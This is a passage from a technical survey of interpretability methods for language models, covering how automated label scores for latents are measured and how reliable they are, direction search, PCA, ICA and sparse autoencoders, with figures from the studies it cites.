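Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the passages. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. With only 81 labels, fuzzing's higher correlation could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that simulation's extra compute makes it more accurate. Two other new scores did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.32. One measures whether the label makes a passage easier for a language model to predict, and the other compares numerical summaries of the label and the passage. The second takes so little compute that Paulo and colleagues still recommend it for a first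 pass.

They also used the new scores to test how best to choose examples for writing labels. They scored more than 500 latents, each on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range. Labels written from top examples alone were better at rejecting inactive passages but worse at recognising active ones, especially weakly active ones. A test that used only top passages would have hidden this weakness and made those labels look better than they were.

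### How far a score depends on luck

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a latent keeps its score when somebody repeats the measurement. They took about 250 latents from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and changed one part of the procedure at a time. For each change, they computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It would be 1 if every latent kept its score, and about 0 if the differences were all luck. They regard anything below 0.5 as poor.

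| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores were stable when only the wording of a label changed, but drawing new passages from the same corpus changed the ranking of latents almost completely. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Detection rankings were no more consistent. Averages over all latents varied much less. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different corpora.

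Some of the sensitivity to the corpus may be legitimate, since a latent for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, two general text collections, where specialised latents are a less plausible explanation.

They advise against using fuzzing alone, although it agrees well with human ratings. Both findings can be true, because a score can be right on average and still be too noisy to rank individual latents.

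Despite these results, the scores may still be useful for telling a good direction from a bad one. All 250 latents came from one trained autoencoder, and if they were about equally interpretable, there was little real difference for any score to detect. Separating a typical latent from a random direction is an easier task. The scores are less reliable for picking the best of hundreds of decent candidates, because the winner will often be one whose sample happened to raise its score.

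### Searching with the score as the objective

Bills and colleagues credit the idea of searching for directions to Leo Gao, a member of the team. Since neurons are often polysemantic, many of them have no short, accurate label to find. So the team looked for a weighted combination of neurons that did have one. Starting from a random direction, they alternated between two steps:

1. Find a good label for the current direction, using the explain, simulate and score procedure.
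2. Hold the simulated values fixed and adjust the direction to raise their correlation with its true values.

The second step works because the correlation is a smooth function of the direction once the predictions are fixed, so gradient ascent can increase it. The best direction also has a formula. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the predictions, then the correlation is highest along C⁻¹c. This is ordinary linear regression, with the simulator's predictions in place of human annotations. The result is a read direction, because it is chosen only for how well it detects what the explanation describes.

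In layer 10, the directions this search found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718. Neurons in that layer averaged 0.147, and Atkinson and Feucht report that about 98.5% of them scored below 0.718. The search started from random directions rather than neurons, so 0.147 is not its starting score.

The search almost certainly covered the outputs of MLP neurons, not the residual stream. It was meant to work around polysemantic neurons, and the team compared its results with neurons in the same layer. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, puts the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL at 307,200, which is exactly 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons. The difference matters because single coordinates of the residual stream are not a natural baseline in the way that single neurons are in an MLP block.

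Any search of this kind can easily overfit. Ten passages of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens, and a direction in GPT-2 Small has 768 adjustable numbers. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, some direction will match any 640 predictions exactly, even if the predictions are nonsense. A direction in a layer of 6,400 neurons has even more adjustable numbers. The final score therefore has to come from passages that neither step used, preferably with many more tokens than there are dimensions.

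The two steps also do nothing to stop separate runs from finding the same direction, so many starting points could lead to one that is very easy to label. Comparing the cosines between the results can miss such duplicates. If two coordinates always take the same value, for example, the directions along them are orthogonal but give identical values on every token. It is safer to also compare the values that two directions give on a large sample of text. Forcing each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones would prevent duplicates, but it would also rule out distinct features that tend to occur together.

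Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on the residual stream, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Later work has tended to hold the direction fixed and optimise something else. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to write better labels for the latents of a sparse autoencoder in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding labels according to how the latents actually respond. The version trained only to imitate existing labels did worst on all three measures, and each of two rounds of training with this reward improved it. The MAEM of De Schamphelaere and colleagues also holds the direction fixed and optimises the text.

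Nobody seems to know how well direct search would work in a model like GPT-2 Small. The gain from 0.147 to 0.718 is far too large to dismiss as sampling luck, and the language models that can write and test labels have since become much better. But the result shows only that directions with high scores exist in one layer of MLP neurons, not that the model uses them or that a high score makes them worth finding.

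### Accurate labels that say little

OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons, about a third of a percent of the total, with labels that scored at least 0.8, and judged most of these neurons not very interesting. A search that maximises the score might well find similarly uninteresting results, because the simplest patterns are the easiest to label.

*Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, a post by someone who put a set of GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia, describes a latent that is active on the token "red" wherever it occurs, including inside "Credentials". Only about 35% of its activations involve the colour. The label "the letters 'red'" would be accurate, and the latent is monosemantic in a sense, but it reveals little about the model. This latent comes from an MLP block, but the early layers of the residual stream are also bound to contain directions that detect single tokens, because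 the stream starts out as the embedding of the current token.

A lookup table helps expose these cases. The researcher computes the direction's average value on each token and uses these averages as predictions on new text. If the predictions are nearly perfect, the direction depends almost entirely on the current token. Bills and colleagues included such a table among their comparisons.

The same post describes a label that was too narrow. All 20 of a latent's top examples contained "love", and GPT-4 labelled the latent accordingly. The latent also stayed active when "hate" replaced "love", but not when "like" did. Scoring the "love" label on top examples would not have revealed the mistake.

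### Directions best described by their effects

All the scores so far measure how well a label predicts when a direction is active, but not what the direction does. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" would get the same score either way.

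For some latents, the effect is much easier to describe than the trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. It is active in the wide variety of contexts where such words are likely to come next, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6. Describing the trigger well would require the explainer to reconstruct much of what the model had computed up to that layer, whereas describing the effect only requires finding a pattern in the output.

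They therefore proposed an intervention score. The model writes some text normally and some with the latent's contribution changed. A second language model reads each text, and the score is how much more probable it finds the label after reading the changed version than after reading the normal one. Interventions must be equally strong for a fair comparison, because a strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and such output is trivially easy to describe.

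In that layer, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A search that used only fuzzing or simulation scores would discard many of these latents. Latents from a trained autoencoder also had higher intervention scores than those from a randomly initialised one, which is some evidence that the intervention score measures something real.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write output-based labels from the tokens that a latent promotes, which takes less compute because it requires no corpus search or generated text. For the reputation latent, a list of promoted words would probably be more useful than any number of activating passages. Like the logit lens, the method is weaker in early layers, and it would help little with a latent that only triggers further processing without directly promoting particular words.

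The evidence suggests that labels based on triggers predict effects poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports tests of the labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts the labels named. Scores for triggers may not even depend on the model having learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings these scores didn't distinguish trained Pythia models from randomly initialised ones.

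### Scoring a whole set of directions

A set of directions can be poor even if every member has an accurate label. It might contain ten near-copies of one direction and none at all for an important feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have piled up measures for sparse autoencoders without saying what a good set of latents is for. Their answer is that the latents should be "atomic interpretable units", basic parts that an explanation of the model can refer to without splitting them further. They derive five criteria:

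| Criterion | What it requires | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents for the same concept | Cosines between write directions |
| Completeness | A latent for every concept | Accuracy of the rebuilt activations |
| Monosemanticity | No latent for two unrelated concepts | How well a label predicts activation |
| No dead units | Every latent has some use | How often each latent is active |
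| Sparsity on each input | Few latents active at once | Average number of active latents |

The first four criteria together require a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The fifth is for the reader, since nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms. The one-to-one match is hard to check because no one has a list of the concepts in a language model or knows how finely to divide them. For example, "dog" might be one concept or a hundred. Zhang and Wang accept that, for real models, the tests provide evidence about whether a set meets the criteria but can't settle it.

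For monosemanticity, they introduce a score called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation of all latents on that token. DAME ranks latents by average dominance, splits them into four groups and samples from each, so that an average over thousands of latents doesn't obscure the few that account for much of the activation. It doesn't multiply any latent's score by its dominance.

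The test is a ranking task. A language model is given the label and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range, and has to put them in order. The score is how often it gets the order exactly right, so guessing would give about 17%. This partly fixes the problem with peaks, because a label that describes only the strongest activations doesn't help to order the other two passages. In a test with 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared each correct label with one that swapped the middle and high activations. DAME gave the correct label the higher score all 80 times. A method that predicts activation strength in ten steps, like that of Bills and colleagues, did so 67 times, and scores based on active-or-inactive judgements did so at most 22 times. The swap left the set of active passages unchanged, so the poor result for active-or-inactive scores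 is expected.

One of their criticisms of detection is less convincing because it assumes that passages are sampled at random, whereas half the passages in Paulo and colleagues' main tests were active. If a latent is very rare, a random sample of text may contain no active passages, so a wrong label would pass if the scorer always answered "inactive".

Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders, including Bloom's, and sampled over 28,000 latents. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active latents held 7.8% of the activation on a typical input, and in some they held over 30%. In an unweighted average over a dictionary the size of Bloom's, ten latents get 0.04% of the weight. Some concentration is inevitable, since if 60 latents are active on each token and the same ten are always among them, those ten would hold 17% of the activation even at average strength.

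The most dominant quarter of latents got an average DAME score of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but fairly consistent, appearing in 65% of the autoencoders. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active equally often, so it isn't just an effect of frequency. It was five to six points in two autoencoder designs that keep a fixed number of latents active, on each token or on average, and absent in two others. Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as those contributing most to the model's computation, but they measured dominance as a share of the autoencoder's activation, and a large activation needn't have a large effect on the output.

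The evidence on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine between their write directions was at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

In Pythia-160M, for example, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and their write directions have a cosine of 0.74. In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each write direction at 18 positions where neither latent was active. The first direction raised the logit of a chosen token, "aim", by an average of 0.56, and the second raised it by 0.61. Each latent could have an accurate label and score well in detection or fuzzing, but finding out how much they overlap would require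 comparing their write directions or effects.

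## Directions chosen by variance and by non-Gaussianity

Scoring candidate directions with a language model takes a lot of compute, and the scores are noisy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are older statistical methods that choose directions without using the text, leaving the labelling for later. PCA picks the directions along which the activations vary most, while ICA picks those along which their distribution looks least like a bell curve.

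### Principal component analysis

PCA on one layer of a model takes four steps:

1. Run text through the model and stack the activations into a matrix X, with one row per token.
2. Subtract the average activation from every row.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n, where n is the number of rows. The variance of the scores along any direction u is then uᵀCu.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions that C stretches without turning. Each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it.

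The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the highest variance of any direction. The next has the highest variance of any direction orthogonal to the first, and so on, up to 768 components in GPT-2 Small. A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds up these shares to estimate how many dimensions of the residual stream a model uses.

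Unlike an explanation score, variance can be maximized exactly with a single standard calculation. But the result depends heavily on which activations go into X and how they are preprocessed. For example, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses only the last token of each prompt. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) does not subtract the mean, so that the origin stays in place in its plots. Without this subtraction, a large average activation can dominate the first component.

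### What the first components capture

In the middle layers of many models, the first component mostly separates a few abnormal tokens from all the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the ten models they studied. They then recomputed it without the first token of each text:

| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without the first token |
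|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |

The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Early MLP blocks write these values, which turn the tokens into "attention sinks" that draw attention from later positions. A few such tokens are enough to dominate PCA. Suppose 1% of tokens lie 50 times as far from the ordinary tokens' mean as ordinary tokens typically do. The variance between the two groups is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25 times the variance among the ordinary tokens, so the first component accounts for about 96% of the total variance.

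Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 but not in the Pythia models, where other tokens must also have unusually large activations. The first component's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% in layer 12 but only 11% in layer 23.

Later principal components often track position. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding, and Ning and colleagues found that these vectors form a helix in GPT-2 Large. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) isolated position in a different transformer by averaging the vectors at each position over 1,000 random sentences, which cancelled out differences in content. Position took up all 128 dimensions at the input but had only three dominant dimensions after the encoding stage. Subtracting such averages before running PCA should remove much of the effect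 of position.

The top components also often encode word frequency. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) found that the top two components of word vectors that ignore context largely encoded how common a word is, and proposed removing a few top components. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports the same pattern for the top two components in BERT and XLNet, while GPT-2's vectors mostly shared one direction. Given Delisle and Tan's figures, the first token may partly explain that shared direction.

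GPT-2 Small has a word-frequency direction among its output word vectors. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces it to a constant bias vector that the model adds just before the unembedding. This direction may not appear in the activations before the bias is added. In BERT, those activations had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the corresponding bias.

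According to work that Ferrando and colleagues review, the size of the outlier coordinates also correlates strongly with how often a token appeared in training, and ablating these coordinates makes models noticeably worse. So a high-variance direction can be important to a model's performance even if a reader can learn very little about the text from it.

### Why high variance need not mean a readable direction

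Even with no outliers, PCA can mix features together. In the earlier example, a model writes feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8). If the two are independent, equally strong and equally common, the first component is (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between them and accounts for 80% of the variance. Its score is 0.89 whether only A or only B is present, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second component scores 0.45 for A and −0.45 for B, so it also responds to both features.

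If the two write directions were orthogonal, PCA still could not identify them, because the variance would be the same along every direction in the plane and any pair of orthogonal directions would be an equally good answer.

Choosing directions by variance also puts rare features at a disadvantage, and most of the features that people hope to find are rare. A feature that adds a vector of length a on a fraction p of tokens contributes variance a²p(1 − p), which is small when p is small.

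There is also some direct evidence that variance predicts interpretability poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* correlated the explanation scores of residual stream latents with simple statistics of their activations. The paper's table gives correlations of 0.02 for variance and 0.15 for kurtosis, although its text gives 0.24 for kurtosis. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

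### Independent component analysis

ICA begins like PCA but then discards the information about variance:

1. **Centre** the activations by subtracting their average, μ.
2. **Whiten** them by computing z = Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ(x − μ), where the columns of V are the principal components and Λ holds their eigenvalues. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and the scores along any two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated.
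3. **Rotate** the axes until the scores along each one are as far from Gaussian as possible.

A mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, so directions with very non-Gaussian scores are likely to mix only a few quantities.

In the example with features A and B, whitening makes the two write directions orthogonal. A rotation can then align one axis with each feature if the features are non-Gaussian. Converting these axes back to the original coordinates gives the earlier read directions, (0.8, −0.6) for A and (0, 1) for B.

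The simplest way to measure distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. If z₁, …, zₙ are the scores along a direction v and z̄ is their average, then

κ(v) = [(1/n) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)⁴] / [(1/n) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]² − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a Gaussian. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves it unchanged.

A feature that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean is 0.0096. Dividing 0.0096 by the square of the variance gives 98, so the feature's excess kurtosis is about 95, compared with 0 for a direction whose scores are Gaussian.

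| Direction | Variance | Excess kurtosis | Rank in PCA | Rank in ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature equal to 1 on 1% of tokens | 0.0099 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaussian scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The feature would have to be more than ten times as strong for PCA to rank it first. Its excess kurtosis would be 95 at any fixed strength, and higher if the strength varied from token to token. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) models a sparse feature as one that is usually zero and otherwise takes a Gaussian value. Such a feature has an excess kurtosis of 297 if it is active on 1% of tokens.

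A search that increases excess kurtosis can move towards the feature even when it starts some distance away. After whitening, a direction at an angle θ from the feature has an excess kurtosis of 95 cos⁴θ if the rest of its score is Gaussian, which gives 53 at 30 degrees and 24 at 45 degrees. Random directions in a large space have an excess kurtosis close to zero. If all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small carried an independent feature like this one, a random direction in the whitened space would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.4.

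FastICA, the usual algorithm, replaces kurtosis with a measure that is less sensitive to extreme scores. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, write its objective as

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ G((ZWᵀ)ᵢⱼ), subject to WWᵀ = I

Here the rows of Z are the whitened activations, the rows of W are the directions, and G(s) = log cosh s. The condition keeps the directions orthogonal in the whitened space. For large scores, G grows in proportion to the score rather than to its fourth power.

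The quantity to maximise is the distance between the average of G and its value for a Gaussian, which is about 0.37. Heavy tails lower the average, so sparse features lie below the Gaussian value. The feature in the example, rescaled to a variance of 1, has an average of only 0.10. FastICA starts from an initial rotation and repeatedly moves every direction towards an extreme of the average of G, until the directions stop changing.

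### Getting ICA to work on activations

Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They fitted each layer separately on a million activations from a sample of the Pile. Ordinary FastICA often failed to converge. The standard rule accepts a fit only when every direction has stopped moving, so a few slow or oscillating directions can make it reject the fit for a whole layer.

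The first of their three changes was to divide each activation by its length before centring, which stops a few enormous activations from dominating the fit. Whitening alone doesn't always stop them from doing so. In their own experiments with whitening, Delisle and Tan add a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before dividing, presumably to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. In GPT-2 that constant is more than twice the average of the other 767 eigenvalues, so most directions have much less than the intended variance.

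The second change was to accept a layer if 95% of its directions had settled, and to mark the rest as unstable. The number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that passed rose from 2 to 10:

| Rule for accepting a layer | Raw activations | Length-normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction has settled | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% have settled | 6 | 10 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the gain, raising the count from 2 to 8 under the strict rule. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han's third change was to keep halving the number of directions until the fit passed, so some layers have fewer directions than dimensions.

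A fit can settle without being correct. With only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict rule, compared with 8 when a million were used. But 1,000 points can hardly determine 768 directions, and a search for heavy tails in such a small sample may just find directions that single out individual tokens.

The ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random ones in all three models, as they should if the fit worked. They also had higher excess kurtosis than the write directions of public sparse autoencoders, but that comparison favours ICA. It uses ICA's read directions, which the algorithm chose to make the scores non-Gaussian, while scores along a write direction also include interference from overlapping features. The autoencoders' directions were also clearly less Gaussian than random ones, which is more informative because the autoencoders were not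 trained to find non-Gaussian directions.

### How much context a direction needs

A direction with high kurtosis may respond to a single word or to the subject of a whole document. To find out which, Liu and Han measured each direction's effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens the model needs to see before the direction responds. For each direction, they took the strongest example and every other example with the same sign and at least half its score, usually about 20 in all. They then ran the model on only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The ERF of an example is the shortest length at which the direction has its original sign and is among the 15 strongest at the last token. The direction's ERF is the average over its examples. Shortening a text also moves its last token to an earlier position, so the measure doesn't completely isolate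 the effect of removing words.

Most directions in the early layers depended only on the current token. Directions that depended on the most context were often most common in the middle layers, but the late layers still had many single-token detectors.

Directions with higher kurtosis tended to have smaller receptive fields, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Individual directions depart from the trend in both directions:

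| Model and layer | Label | ERF | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | The words "water" and "removed" | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | Reference to a spokesperson | 5.3 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 25 | Citation marker | 7.5 | 94 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, layer 23 | Memorised string in code (low confidence) | 11+ | 184 |

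Liu and Han suggest that this explains why directions with high kurtosis tend to get better explanation scores. A detector for one word is easy to label because the word appears in every top example. If they are right, some of the link between kurtosis and interpretability reflects how simple the patterns are, and a search for high kurtosis will favour narrow token detectors over directions that track properties of the wider text.

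### Whether people can label the directions

Liu and Han drew 50 directions at random from each model, 150 in all, including some from the embedding layer. Annotators labelled only the side of each direction, positive or negative, that had the strongest example. They read high-scoring examples and, if the pattern was unclear, also read examples with middling, near-zero and opposite-sign scores. They then wrote prompts that should activate the direction and similar prompts that shouldn't, and revised the label until it predicted the results.

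The "after" direction scored −22.7 on that word in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, the strongest score of any direction. When "through" replaced "after", the direction scored +1.5 and ranked 21st. The gaming direction scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about dinner.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
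| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

142 of the 150 directions got a label of some kind. In GPT-2 Small, 38 of them responded mainly to particular words, short phrases or spelling, such as tokens containing the letter Z.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts. The expert found full support for 121 of them and partial support for the other 6. However, this expert had seen the original labels, and some labels counted as supported even though the suggested revisions were substantial. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became the full stop at the end of a title in a list of references, and "Water, Removed" became just the token "water".

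These results are hard to compare with those for other kinds of direction, because the annotators didn't apply the same procedure to random directions, principal components or sparse autoencoder latents. In the earlier BERT study, even random directions usually seemed to have a theme. Testing labels on matched prompts is much stricter, so random directions would probably do far worse here, but the audit didn't measure how much worse. The sample also excluded directions that had failed to converge.

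The labels are more informative when several directions are read together. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a paragraph that used the word "bank" four times, twice about money and twice about a river. At the embedding layer, where the model has not yet used any context, all four uses had the same strongest directions. By layer 10, the first riverside "bank", which followed "sitting on the grassy", had directions labelled "Crouch, Sit" and "Body Movement". The second was in the phrase "a bank of earth", but the model had processed the text only up to "bank", and the sentence had just mentioned accounts and vaults. Its strongest directions still included "Investment". No single direction separated the two meanings, and each use was a different mixture of directions.

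### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

For each ICA direction, Liu and Han looked for the closest write direction in a public sparse autoencoder for the same layer, ignoring sign. Most had a moderately close match, with tails of very weak and very strong ones. Three of GPT-2 Small's audited directions show the range:

| ICA direction | Highest cosine with a latent | That latent on the ICA direction's top example |
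|---|---|---|
| "Water, Removed", layer 0 | 0.10 | Inactive |
| "After", layer 0 | 0.44 | Strongest of all latents |
| Conditional repetition, layer 10 | 0.75 | 14th strongest |

A set of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions should contain one with a cosine of about 0.15 with a given direction, so the first match is no better than chance. The second match shows that two directions with a moderate cosine can still seem to detect the same thing. When Liu and Han plotted both kinds of direction over a sentence about a bank, the latents mostly peaked on single tokens, while some ICA directions stayed active across "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

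They also used close matches to check the labels on Neuronpedia. The latent that matched "conditional repetition" had a label about numbers and symbols in mathematics or programming, yet it also fired on repeated text that wasn't code. The Neuronpedia label was therefore too narrow, but the annotators had low confidence in "conditional repetition", so the right label remains unclear.

### What ICA can and cannot replace

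ICA is regarded as a second-best method mainly because of a 2023 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which ranked it behind sparse autoencoders and ahead of PCA on Pythia-70M. In layer 4, ICA matched the autoencoders. The paper used a standard ICA implementation of the kind that Liu and Han found unreliable on activations, so its results may understate what ICA can do. Too little data is a less likely reason for ICA's lower ranking, since the paper fit ICA on about 4 million activations, four times as many as Liu and Han used.

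Liu and Han report that ICA was competitive with public autoencoders on benchmark probes, but they did not repeat the 2023 comparison using the better fitting procedure. Nobody seems to have compared explanation scores for the two methods on the same small model since. Their results are a good reason to try ICA first on a new model, because it avoids training a large dictionary, but they don't show that its directions are at least as readable as an autoencoder's.

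ICA also returns at most one direction per dimension, so at most 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small, compared with the 24,576 latents in each of Bloom's autoencoders. Under superposition, many features must therefore share a direction or be missed. In the earlier plane with three features, if the features are independent and equally common, the activations already vary equally in every direction and whitening does nothing. ICA then has the same problem as any orthogonal search. If one direction matches feature 1, the other mixes features 2 and 3, one on each side. An audit that labels only the stronger side could give that mixture a clear label and miss one of the two features.

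Liu and Han call their labels working hypotheses, and high kurtosis does not guarantee a good label. One direction in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B had an excess kurtosis of 75, but the annotators could say only that it involved apostrophes.

Common features are especially hard for ICA to find. The excess kurtosis of a feature that is either present or absent falls as the feature becomes more common, and reaches zero when the feature is present on about 21% of tokens. FastICA's own measure hardly helps, since such a feature scores 0.37 on it, the same as a Gaussian to two decimal places. ICA would therefore have almost no basis for selecting the feature's direction, even if the model relied heavily on that feature.

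## Directions learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, which can contain many more directions than the activations have dimensions, whereas ICA is limited to one direction per dimension. Training adjusts the directions until a few of them are enough to reconstruct each activation closely.

### From activation to latents and back

An SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

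1. **The encoder** subtracts a fixed vector from x, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's read direction, and adds a separate bias for each latent.
2. **The threshold** sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. The biases usually end up negative, so a latent stays at zero unless its score is clearly positive.
3. **The decoder** multiplies each latent's value by its write direction, adds up these vectors and adds the fixed vector back.

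In symbols:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The rows of Wₑ are the read directions, the columns of W_d are the write directions, f lists the latents' values, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over many activations. The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The real aim is to limit the number of active latents, known as L0. But this count stays the same when a value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so gradient descent can't use it directly.

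The write directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could double the length of a write direction and halve the latent's value, which would halve the latent's penalty without changing the rebuilt activation.

In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, three latents with the right directions reconstruct any single feature exactly, because the threshold removes the interference. PCA and ICA can find only two directions in that plane.

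The encoder only quickly approximates the best choice of latents, because finding the best few for a given activation is a hard search problem. Mendoza-Smith (2026) reports in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that slower algorithms that choose one latent at a time can reconstruct activations more accurately from the same dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic algorithms of this kind in *Towards Monosemanticity* but chose the SAE, partly because it can train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is structured much like an MLP block and should have similar power.

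### Variants

The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it makes active latents too weak. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2. Setting the latent to 1 costs 0.20, all of it penalty. Setting it to 0.9 costs 0.01 in squared error and 0.18 in penalty, a total of 0.19, so training prefers the weaker value. Most later designs replace the penalty or the threshold to avoid this problem, while Matryoshka SAEs change what the latents have to rebuild:

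| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, with no L1 penalty |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that k is only an average |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold, and leaves values above it unchanged |
| Matryoshka | Requires the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on |

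TopK lets the user set the exact number of active latents per token, but that number is the same for a comma as for a token in a complicated passage. With k = 32 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, BatchTopK instead keeps the 32,000 largest values across the batch, so the number can vary from token to token.

In an ordinary SAE, the bias affects both whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. JumpReLU separates these effects by using a threshold. Suppose a latent should be inactive for any score below 0.3. With ReLU and a read vector of fixed length, this requires a bias of −0.3, which also reduces a score of 1 to 0.7. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.3 leaves the score at 1.

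A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is trained on the sum of the reconstruction losses from several groups of latents, each containing the previous one. If the group sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents contribute to all three rebuilt activations, and the last 12,000 contribute only to the third. Training therefore tends to put common, general features in the earlier latents and specialised ones in the later latents. A Matryoshka SAE can use any of the other three ways of limiting active latents.

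### What the user has to choose

An SAE normally covers one layer, so researchers must choose which layer to study. They also choose the number of latents, the number active on each token and the training text. For example, Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small have 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream, and each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens.

Bloom used the same λ in every layer, but the number of active latents still rose from about 12 per token in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, before falling to between 50 and 60 in the last two. The number likely rose because activations get longer with depth. Doubling their length multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty only by two, so the same λ has less effect in later layers.

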